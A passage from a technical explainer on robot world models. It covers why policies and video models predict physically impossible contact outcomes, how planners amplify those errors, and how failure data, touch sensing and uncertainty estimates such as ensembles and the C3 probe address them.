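- The valid actions form at least two separate groups with forbidden actions between them.

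Under these assumptions, a policy that uses both routes must have a probability greater than zero of sending the arm through the bottle.

That probability could be tiny, so Soh and Lim also derive a lower limit on it. The limit is higher when the forbidden gap is wider, and lower when the output can change faster as the noise changes. In the cup example, the gap is 10 cm, and the model can predict the height from a single noise value drawn from a standard bell curve. If the height can change by at most 50 cm per unit of noise, crossing the gap takes up a band of noise values at least 0.2 units wide. To leave about 30% of samples on one side and 70% on the other, the band must lie where the curve's density is about 0.35, so at least roughly 7% of samples show a cup in mid-air. A model ten times as steep would lower this minimum to about 0.7%. The limit still applies if the model uses more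 noise values.

In the paper's tests on small artificial problems, the share of forbidden actions grew with the width of the gap relative to the model's steepness, as the theory predicts. It could also grow roughly in proportion to the number of separate groups the model covered.

Soh and Lim prove their results for policies, which output actions. They leave models that also predict the world for future work. The mathematics doesn't depend on what the output represents, so the assumptions about noise and continuity carry over to a world model that generates a state by diffusion or flow matching. Those assumptions don't cover a model that chooses among discrete symbols.

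The assumption about separate groups is harder to satisfy. It holds if the cup can only be at 0 or 10 cm at the moment in question. But a cup that slips out of a weak grip passes through every height on the way down, so 7 cm may be a real outcome, though a rare and brief one. The proof also doesn't apply when the starting state and the action fully determine the result and the model has enough information to predict it, because the model then needs to produce only one outcome and there is no gap between outcomes.

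A similar problem can arise from the action itself. Suppose a model's predictions change continuously with the gripper's position, and it correctly predicts a lift when the fingers are on the rim and no lift when they are 2 cm to the side. Somewhere between those positions, it must predict that the cup rises only partway, to 7 cm. A planner that draws candidate actions from bell curves will sometimes draw one from the range of positions where the model predicts a partial lift. This argument goes beyond what Soh and Lim prove, and the range could be extremely narrow if the predictions change steeply enough there.

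**Hitting a thin target.** Contact creates a second difficulty, which doesn't require separate outcomes. Soh and Lim describe a side grasp on a mug with seven numbers, but the ideal grasps vary in only two ways: the angle around the mug and the height. If an action may miss an ideal grasp by at most δ, the share of valid samples is no higher than

C · δ⁷⁻² · p_max

where p_max is the highest probability density near the ideal grasps and C is a constant that depends on their geometry. Halving the tolerance divides this limit by 2⁵ = 32, unless the policy concentrates its samples 32 times as densely. It can do this by squeezing a large region of noise into a small region of actions, or by mapping many separate regions of noise to the same actions. If it does neither, most of its grasps will be invalid. Diffusion and flow models can squeeze gently over many refinement steps, and the minimum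 number of steps grows only with the logarithm of 1/δ.

When two fingers hold a cup, the gap between each finger and the cup is exactly zero, so any spread in the predicted positions puts the fingers slightly inside the cup or slightly away from it. If that spread is much wider than the tolerance on each gap, halving the tolerance leaves only about a quarter as many acceptable samples, because both gaps have to be right at once. A one-millimetre error may be invisible in a video, but under the contact rules it determines whether a finger can exert any force on the cup.

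### Feeding predictions back in

Suppose each step of a rollout adds an error of at most b and multiplies the existing error by at most g. After n steps, the error is at most

b(1 + g + g² + … + gⁿ⁻¹)

Suppose each step multiplies the existing error by g and adds a new error b of 1 mm. Starting from no error, the total after ten steps is 10 mm if g is 1, 26 mm if g is 1.2 and 113 mm if g is 1.5. While the arm moves through free space, g may stay close to 1. At a grasp it can be 100, because a 1 mm error beside the rim can become a 10 cm error in the height of the cup.

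Impossible states also make the next prediction worse because they are unlike anything in the training data. Recordings of the real world contain no cubes halfway into a table, so a network that predicts one must continue without similar examples. Pfrommer and colleagues saw this in their ordinary network, whose predicted cube often kept moving after the real one had come to rest. Similarly, after a world model predicts a floating cup, its next frame may show the cup falling, hovering or back in the gripper, and little in its training data determines which.

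A model that predicts single steps accurately can still produce a poor rollout. Parmar and colleagues compared simple networks with recurrent ones, which use a history of past states. The recurrent networks were always better at predicting a single step, but with hard contact they were worse over 50 steps. The researchers suspect that a history helps a network extrapolate smooth motion but stops helping when velocity changes almost instantly. Training on whole rollouts would directly address the mismatch between single-step and rollout accuracy, but it makes optimisation harder, and the difficulty can grow exponentially with rollout length.

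Other ways of using history may work better. *TRACE* (2026), a learned simulator for flowing grains, stores a separate memory for each pair of touching particles and enforces the friction limit when it calculates their forces. Its position error over long rollouts was 31% to 62% lower than that of two earlier graph networks, and its particles hardly overlapped. Grains differ from grippers, but a held cup also depends on contact that began several steps earlier.

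Soh and Lim use probability to describe how errors accumulate. If a policy has at most a 95% chance of making progress at each step, given that it has done so until then, its chance of completing ten steps is at most 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. For 50 steps it is about 8%. The same multiplication limits how often every frame of a rollout is right. The last frame can be right more often than that, because a model can show a cup floating briefly and then return it to the correct place. But the two-minute replays in WorldOracle suggest that many errors persist, and *Toward Unified Robot Learning* (Mehta, Hazarika and colleagues, 2026) still lists long-horizon prediction among the field's open challenges.

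### How planning selects errors

Model exploitation is a planner's tendency to select plans that look better than they are because of errors in the model. The size of this effect depends on how many candidate plans the planner compares and how their errors are related.

Suppose 100 candidate actions are equally good, and the model's score for each contains an independent, normally distributed error with mean zero and standard deviation s. The planner picks the action with the highest score, which is the one with the largest error. That error is about 2.5s on average, so the planner overrates its choice by that amount even though the model has no bias across all candidates.

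Contact errors are often closer to all-or-nothing. If the model predicts a false grasp for one bad candidate in a thousand, a person watching a few dozen rollouts would probably not see one. The table shows how both kinds of error grow with the size of the search, assuming errors are independent.

| Candidates | Average overrating of the chosen action | Chance of at least one false grasp |
|---|---|---|
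| 1 | 0 | 0.1% |
| 10 | 1.5s | 1% |
| 100 | 2.5s | 10% |
| 800 | 3.2s | 55% |

The first kind of error grows slowly, while a rare false grasp soon becomes likely. If none of the 800 candidates would really work, a false grasp will probably have the best score.

Search still helps when candidates differ in quality, because a high score then partly reflects real quality. If true quality and error follow bell curves with the same spread, the planner overrates the highest-scoring of 100 candidates by about 1.8s rather than 2.5s, and that candidate is also about 1.8s better than average.

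In practice, the errors aren't independent, and the direction of the effect depends on how they are related. If the starting image makes the model too optimistic about every grasp, all the scores rise together. The planner is then overconfident, but the shared error doesn't change its choice. If the errors have a correlation of 0.9, picking the highest score among 100 equally good candidates adds only about 0.8s to the expected overestimate, where s is the standard deviation of each score's error.

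Errors that vary from one region of actions to another are more dangerous, especially in a search that runs in rounds. The cross-entropy method draws new candidates close to the previous winners. If the model falsely predicts a lift for one gripper position just beside the rim, it will probably do so for neighbouring positions too, and the next round will sample more of them. The search can then converge on the error, and the number of candidates no longer indicates how large the overrating will be. (A planner can subtract a penalty where the model is uncertain, but this helps only if the uncertainty is high in the places where the model is wrong.)

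Soh and Lim analyse a related arrangement, in which a planner proposes candidates one at a time and acts on the first that a checking program accepts. If the checker accepts any given bad candidate with probability at most ε, the chance of acting on a bad one within q attempts is at most qε. With ε at 1%, the limit for ten attempts is 10%. This is a worst case, and the real risk is lower if the checker accepts a good candidate early.

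The condition on ε must hold for every bad candidate separately, not just on average. A world model that gives the same answer each time can meet it only if it never makes a false acceptance. If it accepts a particular missed grasp, it accepts that grasp with probability 1, however rare such mistakes are overall. A planner that searches near that grasp will keep proposing it, and running the same model again won't reveal the mistake.

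## What training data and cameras leave out

Training a world model on different data might prevent some of its false predictions. Most robot recordings show a task going well in a few familiar scenes, and cameras can't measure force. Researchers have tried to fill these gaps by adding recordings of failures, collecting data where a model is weak, and putting touch sensors in robots' fingertips.

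### Why a model can ignore the action

Most robot training data consists of successful demonstrations, as *Beyond the Happy Path* (2026) and *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) both point out. A model can fit such data perfectly without using the action.

Suppose every training image of a cup comes with one recorded action, a good grasp, and one outcome, a lift. A model that reads the image and the action can predict the lift, but so can a model that reads only the image. Xu and colleagues turn this into a short proof. If the training data always pairs situation x with the same action π(x), then for any predictor f(x, a) there is another predictor

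h(x) = f(x, π(x))

that ignores the proposed action and makes exactly the same errors on the training data. Fitting that data gives no reason to prefer f to h. They differ only when a planner proposes something new, because h then predicts a lift for every action, including a miss.

A real network won't necessarily end up like h, because it may learn from related situations and people don't always do the same thing in the same situation. But a single failure from the same starting point can give a model that ignores the action a much higher training loss than one that uses it. Suppose training uses the logistic loss, −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the true outcome. For one success and one failure in the same situation, a model that ignores the action can do no better than 50% for each, for a total loss of 2 ln 2, or about 1.39. A model that gives the good action an 88%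 chance of success and the bad one 12% has a total loss of only about 0.25.

### Altering demonstrations until they fail

Xu and colleagues built a method called CureWM to create such pairs.

1. They take a successful demonstration and find where the approach, grasp, carry and placing begin.
2. From a chosen point onwards, they alter the actions in one of the six ways that MiraBench uses, at several severities. Everything before that point stays the same.
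3. They run the altered sequence in a simulator or on a real arm.
4. They label it a success or a failure according to what happened.
5. They fine-tune an already released model on both kinds of run along with its original data, without changing its architecture or training objective.

The third step matters because many altered actions still succeed. Of the 1,680 altered sequences in the main simulated test set, 1,196 succeeded. Even at the highest severity, overshooting the approach caused failure in only 8 of 56 cases. This is a reason for caution about MiraBench, which assumes that its altered actions fail, although its alterations may be stronger.

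The simulated tests used Cosmos Policy, a model that proposes actions, predicts images and gives each action chunk a value meant to reflect eventual success. Xu and colleagues counted a value above 0.5 as a prediction of success. They made 242 examples of failure and 580 of success from LIBERO-Goal, a set of ten simulated tasks, and added them to 2,000 existing recordings. The baseline received the same amount of fine-tuning on the existing recordings alone. Each cell in the table below shows the baseline result first, then the CureWM result.

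| Task set | Optimism bias | AUROC | Successes rated as failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Goal | 79.55% / 30.17% | 0.495 / 0.743 | 31.0% / 38.0% |
| LIBERO-Spatial | 64.03% / 47.68% | 0.522 / 0.629 | 36.3% / 35.0% |
| LIBERO-Object | 53.85% / 37.41% | 0.466 / 0.587 | 57.4% / 59.4% |
| LIBERO-10 | 2.51% / 2.51% | 0.483 / 0.493 | 99.1% / 99.4% |

As an execution gate on LIBERO-Goal, the baseline would have caught 20% of failures and stopped 31% of good sequences, which is worse than chance. CureWM would have caught 70% of failures and stopped 38% of good sequences. This is a large improvement, but few engineers would accept a gate that stops more than a third of good sequences.

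The model already rated almost everything on LIBERO-10 as a failure before CureWM's extra training, and the training didn't fix this. CureWM added no sequences from LIBERO-10, LIBERO-Spatial or LIBERO-Object, but it still helped somewhat on the last two.

The LIBERO-Goal figures are probably slightly too favorable to CureWM. The table shows the best of four separately trained models, whose optimism bias ranged from 30% to 43% and averaged 38%. Also, all but 53 of the 484 test failures came from demonstrations whose original, successful versions were in the training data. On the other 53, the bias fell from 28.3% (15 failures) to 11.3% (6 failures), which is encouraging but comes from only three demonstrations.

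The gains also depended on the kind of failure. AUROC rose from 0.45 to 0.86 for grips that were too weak but stayed near 0.5 for unsteady contact. For tilted wrists, it rose from 0.41 to 0.72, but the share of successes rated as failures also rose, from 35.0% to 68.4%.

The predicted images improved much less than the values. On 231 of the failures, the share with a success-like value fell from 72.7% to 28.1%, while the share with a success-like final image fell only from 55.8% to 45.0%. A gate that uses the value would therefore benefit more than a person who watches the predicted video.

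Fine-tuning can also make the model worse at proposing actions. In RoboCasa, a simulator of household tasks, Cosmos Policy opened a drawer in 28 of 30 attempts before fine-tuning and in 17 of 30 after 5,000 steps of training on altered grasps. After 20,000 steps, it succeeded in 26 of 30. An engineer could avoid this problem by using the original model to propose actions and the fine-tuned copy only to check them, but this requires running both models.

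### Which failures are worth collecting

Xu and colleagues tried the simpler method of letting a policy run and keeping the attempts that went wrong. From 8,000 simulated episodes they collected 238 failures, more than 60% of them on two tasks. They then trained one model on 140 of these failures and another on 140 altered demonstrations. Both training sets had the same number of failures per task and the same successful runs, and both models were trained for the same number of steps.

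They compared the models by their value gap, the average value given to successful actions minus the average value given to failing ones.

| Training data | Value of successful actions | Value of failing actions | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing recordings only | 0.597 | 0.594 | 0.003 |
| With the policy's own failures | 0.559 | 0.545 | 0.014 |
| With altered demonstrations | 0.587 | 0.463 | 0.124 |

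Training on the policy's own failures reduced the model's optimism bias from 79.3% to 66.9%, but mostly because it lowered the values the model gave to good and bad actions almost equally.

The proof about single actions suggests a reason. An altered demonstration shares its first part with a success, so the model has to use the later actions to tell them apart. About half of the policy's failures had a matching success from the same starting state, but the actions differed from the first step. The two sets also differed in the kinds of failure they contained and when those failures occurred, so this may not be the whole explanation. The test also favoured the altered demonstrations, because all its failures came from the same six alterations.

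The labels also have to be correct. When Xu and colleagues labelled every altered sequence a failure without checking, the gap in their longer training runs fell from 0.282 to 0.103.

### Failures on a real arm

For the physical tests, Xu and colleagues used a Franka arm and a video model called Ctrl-World. Forty demonstrations of picking up and placing a cup gave them 140 altered runs, of which 107 failed. Ctrl-World doesn't output a value, so they compared the end of each predicted video with recordings of a real success and a real failure:

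s(a) = d(ẑ, z_fail) − d(ẑ, z_success)

Here ẑ is the latent of the predicted final image, z_fail and z_success are the latents of the recorded final images from the failure and the success, and d is the mean squared distance between two latents. If s is positive, the predicted image looks more like the success than the failure.

The tests used 15 failing action sequences, then another 15 from new demonstrations. The model trained only on successes made success-like predictions for 27 of the 30, compared with 10 for CureWM. AUROC, calculated only from the distance to the recorded success, rose from 0.67 to 0.90.

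Three people who didn't know the project also judged the first 15 predictions, without seeing what had really happened. By majority vote, 8 looked successful before the training on failures and none did afterwards. On the same clips, the distance score gave 13 successes before and 6 after, so it seems to overstate the bias. The predictions still improved by both measures.

This is good evidence that real failures can correct a model for one cup task on one arm. It is weaker evidence of how much failure data alone contributes, because CureWM trained on 145 different recordings and the baseline on 31. Adding 24 altered runs that had succeeded didn't reduce the baseline's bias in the first test. The correction also didn't carry over from the cup task to picking up a cube, which needed its own failure recordings. Computing the score s requires a recording of the real outcome, so a robot can't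 use it to decide whether to act.

Simulating failures would avoid damaging hardware. *Beyond the Happy Path* reports that when contact fails, existing models barely beat a prediction that nothing moves. Training on 62,000 simulated trajectories reduced the error in predicted object positions by 28.2%, and by 35.0% for objects absent from those trajectories. It also reduced the error in the predicted difference between two actions' outcomes by 43.3%. The gain on videos of real failures was smaller. PSNR, a measure of how closely two images match, rose by 0.68 decibels, which is a reduction of about 14% in squared pixel error.

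### Situations the model has barely seen

Besides having few examples of failures, training data may have few examples of cups near the edge of the table or of approaches from the left. In *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, Hansen and Wang (2026) argue that thin coverage of situations and actions is the main cause of hallucination, by which they mean any prediction that looks plausible but departs from reality.

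To test the idea, researchers needed to know exactly what a model had seen, so they built MMBench2, a collection of 427 hours of simulated video from 210 tasks, including robot arms, walking figures and arcade games. They trained a world model with 350 million parameters on 200 of the tasks and kept the other ten for later. They found three types of hallucination, each arising at a different stage of the model.

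- **Perceptual hallucination** starts in the encoder and decoder, before any prediction. Shown a new maze, the model may reproduce the player and the goal correctly but draw the walls of a maze from its training data.
- **Action-marginalised hallucination** means that the prediction hardly depends on the action. This is the predictor h from the proof above.
- **Scene-diverging hallucination** appears as a rollout gets longer and the model predicts an impossible event, such as a ball in the game Pong jumping back into play after a point.

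Hansen and Wang then looked for warning signs that need no labels and no extra training. The first is the round-trip error,

u = ‖ẑ − Encode(Decode(ẑ))‖

Three signs can warn that a prediction is unreliable. For the first, the model decodes its predicted latent ẑ into an image and encodes that image again. The result will differ from ẑ if the predicted scene is unlike anything the encoder and decoder handle well. The second sign appears while the model generates a latent by refining random noise in several steps. If its estimate of the final latent still changes a lot in the later steps, the prediction is unstable. For the third, the model repeats the same prediction from different noise, and a wide spread in the results is a warning. This resembles measuring disagreement between several separately trained models but needs only one.

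All three signs rise when a lot is moving, even if the prediction is good, so Hansen and Wang divide each by the typical amount of motion. On 9,000 test sequences, each sign had an absolute rank correlation of about 0.80 with how poor the rollout was.

They also tested whether the signs could detect two faults. They counted actions as ignored if shuffling them raised the prediction error by 10% or less, and a scene as diverging if the rollout was no closer to the real video than a frozen last frame was. The table gives the AUROC for each.

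| Warning sign | Ignored actions | Diverging scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Round-trip error | 0.887 | 0.919 |
| Instability during refinement | 0.868 | 0.939 |
| Spread between samples | 0.873 | 0.934 |
| Amount of motion alone | 0.803 | 0.927 |
| Number of training frames for the task | 0.596 | 0.534 |

The scores are high, but the comparison rows show that the amount of motion detects diverging scenes about as well as the three signs do, and slightly better than the round-trip error does. The signs are more clearly useful for detecting ignored actions.

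These AUROC figures also seem to come from comparing whole tasks. Every sequence in a task has the same number of training frames, so the AUROC for that number within one task would be exactly 0.5. A measure that distinguishes reliable tasks from unreliable ones may still fail to distinguish a good grasp of a cup from a miss.

The last row counts against a simple version of the coverage argument, since the amount of data for a task barely predicts whether the model will hallucinate on it. A thousand recordings of the same motion cover very little, so variety may matter more than volume. In the tumbling-cube experiments by Parmar and colleagues, a hundred times more data helped far less with hard contact than with soft contact, so filling gaps in the data may not be enough where the outcome changes abruptly.

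### Collecting data where the model is weak

One remedy uses only existing data. Hansen and Wang continued training but sampled every task equally often. Previously, tasks with longer recordings had supplied more of the examples. Rollouts improved by 0.88 decibels, and all three warning signs fell slightly.

Hansen and Wang's other remedy is to gather new data where the model does badly. A planner rolls out candidate action sequences in the world model, picks the one with the highest round-trip error, and carries it out in the simulator. They collected 50 recordings per task this way for the ten unseen tasks, and compared them with 50 from other sources. A planner then used each fine-tuned model to attempt the tasks, with scores scaled from 0 to 1. Random actions scored 0.118. The middle column shows how much closer the rollout was to the real video than a frozen frame was.

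| Source of the new data | Rollout gain over a frozen frame | Planning score |
|---|---|---|
| No new data | −12.5 dB | 0.276 |
| No action at all | +0.7 dB | 0.163 |
| Random actions | +2.7 dB | 0.228 |
| Actions with high round-trip error | +3.0 dB | 0.325 |
| Expert policy | +2.8 dB | 0.362 |
| People playing freely | +3.9 dB | 0.362 |
| All of these together | +4.0 dB | 0.390 |

Training on data collected by searching for the model's weak spots gave a planning score about 90% as high as training on expert data, without needing an expert. The resulting model planned much better than the one trained on random actions, although it predicted images only slightly better, so image quality is evidently a poor guide to planning quality. The planner also starts its search from actions suggested by a program that imitates the recorded behaviour, so random recordings may have given it a poor starting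 point. Each score comes from three episodes per task, so small differences mean little.

Most of the prediction error on new tasks came from the encoder and decoder. Before fine-tuning, they reproduced images from familiar tasks at 38 decibels and from unseen tasks at 17, a more than hundredfold difference in squared error. Retraining only the part that predicts motion barely helped. The encoder and decoder from the video model Wan 2.1 reached almost 37 decibels on the unseen tasks without fine-tuning, so an engineer may not need new robot data to address this type of hallucination.

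Hansen and Wang say that their results may not extend to models with billions of parameters or to real robots with noisy sensors. The collection method would also be harder to use on a real robot, because an arm that seeks out actions the model predicts poorly may drop or hit things more often.

### Contact that the camera can't see

More recordings won't help if the camera can't capture whether the hand is touching the object. When a hand hides the rim of a cup, a firm grip, a light touch and no contact can all produce the same image. A model trained on video has to guess which it is, and *Dexterous Tactile World Model* (2026) notes that this uncertainty about contact carries over into the model's predictions.

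In *Visuo-Tactile World Models*, Higuera, Arnaud and colleagues (2026) added touch sensing to a robot world model. They mounted a four-fingered hand on a Franka arm and fitted each fingertip with a Digit 360, a soft sensor with a small camera inside that films how its surface deforms. One pretrained encoder turns the outside camera's video into latents, and another does the same for the fingertip images. The world model takes both sets of latents and the proposed action, and predicts the next latents for video and touch. The video input covers the last 1.5 seconds and the touch input only the last 0.16 seconds, because contact changes faster than the scene. The training data consisted of 124 demonstrations, about 83 minutes in all, and included failures.

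The researchers compared this model with one that had only the outside camera. Both models received the same real action sequences, and software tracked points on the objects in the predicted and real videos. The error was the Fréchet distance between the predicted and real paths, divided by the length of the real path. The Fréchet distance is roughly the largest gap between two paths when you follow both from start to finish.

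For objects that the robot moved, touch reduced the error by an average of 33% over five tasks. Higuera and colleagues call this a gain in object permanence, because a cube that vanishes inside the hand and reappears elsewhere has a large error. However, a cube that stays visible and drifts also has a large error, so the error alone does not distinguish the two failures. The improvement was statistically significant for placing fruit, pushing fruit and stacking cubes, but not for wiping with a cloth or drawing with a marker.

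They tested whether the models' predictions followed the laws of motion, using objects that nothing was pushing and that should stay still. Adding touch reduced false movement by 29% on average, and by 66% for the cloth. In one example, the hand made a wiping motion just above the cloth. The camera-only model predicted that the cloth would slide and crease, which is a hallucinated contact, while the model with touch predicted much less movement. The gain for stacking cubes was not significant, and the model with touch did slightly, but not significantly, worse with the marker.

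In the planning tests, the robot searched for actions with the cross-entropy method, using 36 candidates in each of 10 rounds. The goal was an image, so touch could help only by improving the predictions. With either model, the robot always reached a button. Touch raised the success rate by 10% for pushing fruit, 11% for stacking cubes, 31% for wiping and 35% for reaching an object and then pushing it. In the last task, the camera-only planner kept stopping the hand slightly above the object, so the push didn't move it.

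In the hovering hand example, a false contact prediction caused a real failure. That example is more convincing than the percentages, which come from only five trials per task, with the same scene and objects as in training. If each trial either succeeds or fails, five trials can produce rates only in steps of 20 points, so the reported gains probably include partial credit for completing one stage of a task.

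### Predicting contact as a separate output

Higuera and colleagues' model predicts touch only as a latent representation. The model in *FeelWorld* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) predicts the probability of contact as a separate output for each future step. It also predicts the camera images, the probability that the object is slipping, and a latent representation of how the sensor's surface deforms.

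Before contact, a touch sensor produces only noise, which could spoil the image prediction. The model therefore uses touch to predict images only when it predicts a contact probability of at least 0.5. This switch works inside the model and can't stop the robot. Keeping the deformation latent as well as the yes-or-no contact signal is probably wise, because reducing touch to a yes-or-no signal made predictions worse in *Dexterous Tactile World Model*, which predicts the movements of human hands.

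Ma and colleagues tested the model on grasping chips, grasping fruit and plugging in a USB connector. About 30% of the recordings were failures. The model's F1 score, which combines precision (the share of predicted events that are real) and recall (the share of real events the model predicts), was 98.1% for contact and 83.4% for slip. Slip occurs in just 0.93% of frames, so a model that never predicted it would be right 99% of the time. For an event this rare, catching 85% of slip frames at 82% precision is a good result.

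The contact score is less informative than it looks because it counts frames. Once a finger is holding something, contact usually continues from one frame to the next, so those frames are easy to predict. The timing of the first touch is harder to predict. The model was off by 0.44 frames on average, or about 0.07 seconds, compared with 0.2 seconds for a contact detector that used only camera features. Around the moment of contact, image error rose above its free-space level by 43% for the camera-only model and by 20% for FeelWorld, whose free-space error was about half as large.

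The planner uses these outputs directly. Until the model predicts contact, the planner scores a candidate only by how close the predicted image is to the goal. After that, it adds a cost for the difference from a target touch reading and another for predicted slip. Ma and colleagues ran 40 trials per task on a real arm, with these numbers of successes:

| Task | Camera only | Touch costs from the start | Touch costs after predicted contact |
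|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 16 | 19 | 33 |
| Fruit | 28 | 30 | 35 |
| USB connector | 15 | 20 | 30 |

With 40 trials per task, this is stronger evidence than the five-trial tests, and the gains for chips and the connector are too large to put down to chance. Their cause is less clear, because the camera-only planner lacked both touch predictions and a touch goal. Some of the improvement may come from telling the robot what a good grip feels like. Higuera and colleagues gave both models the same goal, so their tests isolate the effect of better predictions more cleanly.

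Touch readings also can't show whether a grasp will hold or miss before the robot closes its fingers, because the sensors register no contact in either case. Training with touch data can still help if the model learns from it which images and actions lead to contact. FeelWorld's accurate contact timing suggests that its model has learned this, but timing errors describe only touches that really happened. Neither study reports the share of missed grasps for which its model predicts contact.

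## Estimating and reporting a model's uncertainty

A predicted video of a lifted cup can look equally convincing whether the model learned from hundreds of similar grasps or from none. Before a robot relies on the prediction, it needs an estimate of how likely the prediction is to be wrong, and ideally some indication of why.

Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model has not learned. If the training data contains no approaches to a cup from the left, adding recordings of such approaches could reduce this uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty remains even with more data, because the same observed situation and action can end in different ways. For example, an opaque mug may be full or empty, and a grip that holds an empty mug may drop a full one. More recordings would help the model estimate how often each outcome happens, but not whether the mug on the table is full. To avoid dropping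 it, the robot needs a better sensor or a grip firm enough for both cases.

### What disagreement between models measures

An ensemble is a group of models trained separately on the same task, usually from different random starting weights. Suppose five such models estimate the probability that a grasp will lift a cup as 0.9, 0.8, 0.9, 0.2 and 0.2. The mean is 0.6, but it would also be 0.6 if all five models gave that estimate, so the mean alone does not show how much the estimates differ.

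Entropy puts a number on this difference. For a lift probability p, the entropy in bits is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

It is 1 when p is 0.5 and 0 when the outcome is certain. For M models with probabilities p₁ to p_M and mean p̄, the total splits into two parts:

H(p̄) = (1/M) Σₘ H(pₘ) + D

The average on the right is the uncertainty within the individual models, which engineers usually treat as the aleatoric part. D is the extra uncertainty from disagreement between the models, which they treat as the epistemic part. The last row of the table shows a third group, whose members all give 0.95.

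| Lift probabilities | Mean | Total (bits) | Average within models | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.8, 0.9, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.97 | 0.62 | 0.35 |
| 0.6 from all five | 0.60 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0 |
| 0.95 from all five | 0.95 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0 |

In the first group, about a third of the uncertainty comes from disagreement, so more training data might help. In the second group, none of it does, and the grasp may simply hold six times in ten.

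Most world models output an image or a latent, not a lift probability. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual measure for that case, which is the average squared distance of the predictions from their mean:

u(s, a) = (1/M) Σₘ ‖fₘ(s, a) − μ(s, a)‖²

Here fₘ(s, a) is model m's prediction for state s and action a, and μ is the mean of the predictions. If each model outputs only one predicted state, u measures disagreement between the models and leaves out aleatoric uncertainty.

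### When all the models are wrong together

Suppose all five models give a lift probability of 0.95 for a grasp that will miss. Their disagreement is zero and their total uncertainty is only 0.29 bits, so this grasp looks safer than either of the others. A robot that stops only when the models disagree will attempt it.

Such agreement is likely when the models share a gap in their training data. Xu and colleagues showed that data containing only successes doesn't teach a model to use the action. This applies to all five members, because different starting weights don't add any failed grasps to the recordings.

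Models can also share errors near a contact they have partly learned. Suppose a grasp holds if the fingers are within 10 mm of the ideal position, but the five models have learned limits of 12, 13, 14, 15 and 16 mm. At 14.5 mm, three predict a miss and two predict a lift, so their disagreement is a useful warning. At 11 mm, all five predict a lift, but the real gripper misses.

Disagreement between models appears to track prediction error best in familiar situations, where uncertainty estimates are least needed. In *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026), disagreement between five latent models had a rank correlation of 0.678 with their prediction error when the data resembled the training tasks. With random actions in the same environments, the correlation was 0.027, which is too low to be informative.

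Ensemble disagreement can rank errors well but still be a poor estimate of their size. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (2026) examines a robot world model 100 steps into a rollout. If the ensemble's spread were calibrated, the true value would fall within one standard deviation of the prediction about 68% of the time. For independently trained models, it did so only 15% of the time, and the spread was too small by a factor of 5.2. The released ensemble, whose members share part of their network, was about twice as overconfident, although the sharing may not explain the whole difference. Multiplying the spread by a separate correction factor at each horizon worked best, but on a model that had not seen the test episodes, this succeeded in only 17 of 36 cases.

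An ensemble of five models takes about five times as much computation to train and run as a single model. Sharing layers reduces the computation, but the members are then more likely to make the same mistakes.

### Sampling one model repeatedly

A method that takes less compute is to measure the spread between repeated samples from one generative model, as Hansen and Wang did for one of their warning signs. *EpicWorldModel* (2026) treats such samples as an ensemble and measures uncertainty as the variance of the predicted latents. Each extra sample requires another prediction.

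The variance of these samples doesn't separate the two kinds of uncertainty. A perfect model of a fair coin would produce heads in half its samples, so the variance would be high even though more data couldn't improve the model. If a model was trained without any examples of missed grasps, all its samples might show the robot lifting the object, and the variance would be low despite the gap in the training data.

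Current video models also show too little variety when the outcome is random. *CaliBench* (Sadeghi, Seidenschwarz and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on events with known probabilities, such as the roll of a die or a ball falling through rows of pegs. Each model generated 32 videos of each event from a starting image and a text prompt. Veo 3.1 showed the same face of the die in all 32 videos, and in another scene it made a person at a T-junction turn the same way every time. The outcome frequencies differed significantly from the true probabilities in 28 of the 44 combinations of model and event that produced enough usable videos.

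These results show that 32 matching samples can come from a model that has collapsed onto one outcome. On one model, Sadeghi and colleagues could lower the setting that makes a video follow its prompt more closely. This gave more varied outcomes, but also more videos in which the outcome was unreadable. None of the events was a robot grasp, so the results don't give an error rate for contact.

Random sampling can miss rare failures even when the model is well calibrated. If a cup slips in 5% of cases, ten independent samples will all miss the slip with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. Seeing it at least once with 95% probability takes 59 samples. *StressDream* (2026) therefore steers generation towards failures while requiring the result to stay plausible. In a test with a simulated car whose control input randomly reversed, this found possible failures that random sampling often missed.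 A steered sample shows that a failure is possible according to the model, but not how likely it is, because steering changes how often failures appear.

### Distance from the training data

Another approach is to ignore the prediction and ask whether the current situation resembles the training data. An engineer can fit an ellipsoid around the latents of familiar scenes and treat anything outside it as unfamiliar. For a latent z, with μ and Σ the mean and covariance of the familiar latents, the usual distance is

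d² = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

*Pixels to Proofs* (2026) fits an ellipsoid to the latents of held-out data and restricts the planner to latents inside it. The check takes little compute because it needs only one distance calculation per latent and no extra predictions. It can also flag a scene unlike any in the data when an ensemble would miss it because all its models confidently make the same prediction.

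This method is weak at contact because states that are close together in the latent space can have very different outcomes. An image of a gripper 2 cm beside the rim looks much like an image of one on the rim, so the missed grasp may be well inside the ellipsoid. An image with a new tablecloth may be outside it, even though the tablecloth has no effect on the grasp. Including the action in the comparison helps only if the distance gives enough weight to the few millimetres that matter. Hansen and Wang found that the amount of training data for a task barely predicted hallucination, which is another reason not to assume that a model's predictions are accurate in familiar situations.

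### C3: learning confidence from past errors

A model can also learn from its past errors which parts of its predictions tend to be wrong. The most direct example for robot video is C3, described in *World Models That Know When They Don't Know* (Mei, Yin and colleagues, 2025). C3 adds a small network, called a probe, to a video model that receives robot actions. During generation, the probe uses the video model's internal features to estimate the probability that each number in the predicted latent is close to the true one.

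For training, they need a definition of "close". Let x̂ be one predicted number, x* the number from the real video, and ε the permitted error. The label y is 1 if

|x̂ − x*| ≤ ε

and 0 otherwise. The probe outputs a confidence q, and one version of its training loss is the Brier score, (q − y)². If predictions of this kind are right 70% of the time, the average loss is

0.7(1 − q)² + 0.3q²

which is lowest at q = 0.7. The same kind of averaging put a predicted cup 7 cm above the table, but an average of zeros and ones is a valid probability. A loss that is lowest only when the stated probability equals the true one is called a strictly proper scoring rule. Cross-entropy, which C3 uses in other versions, is another.

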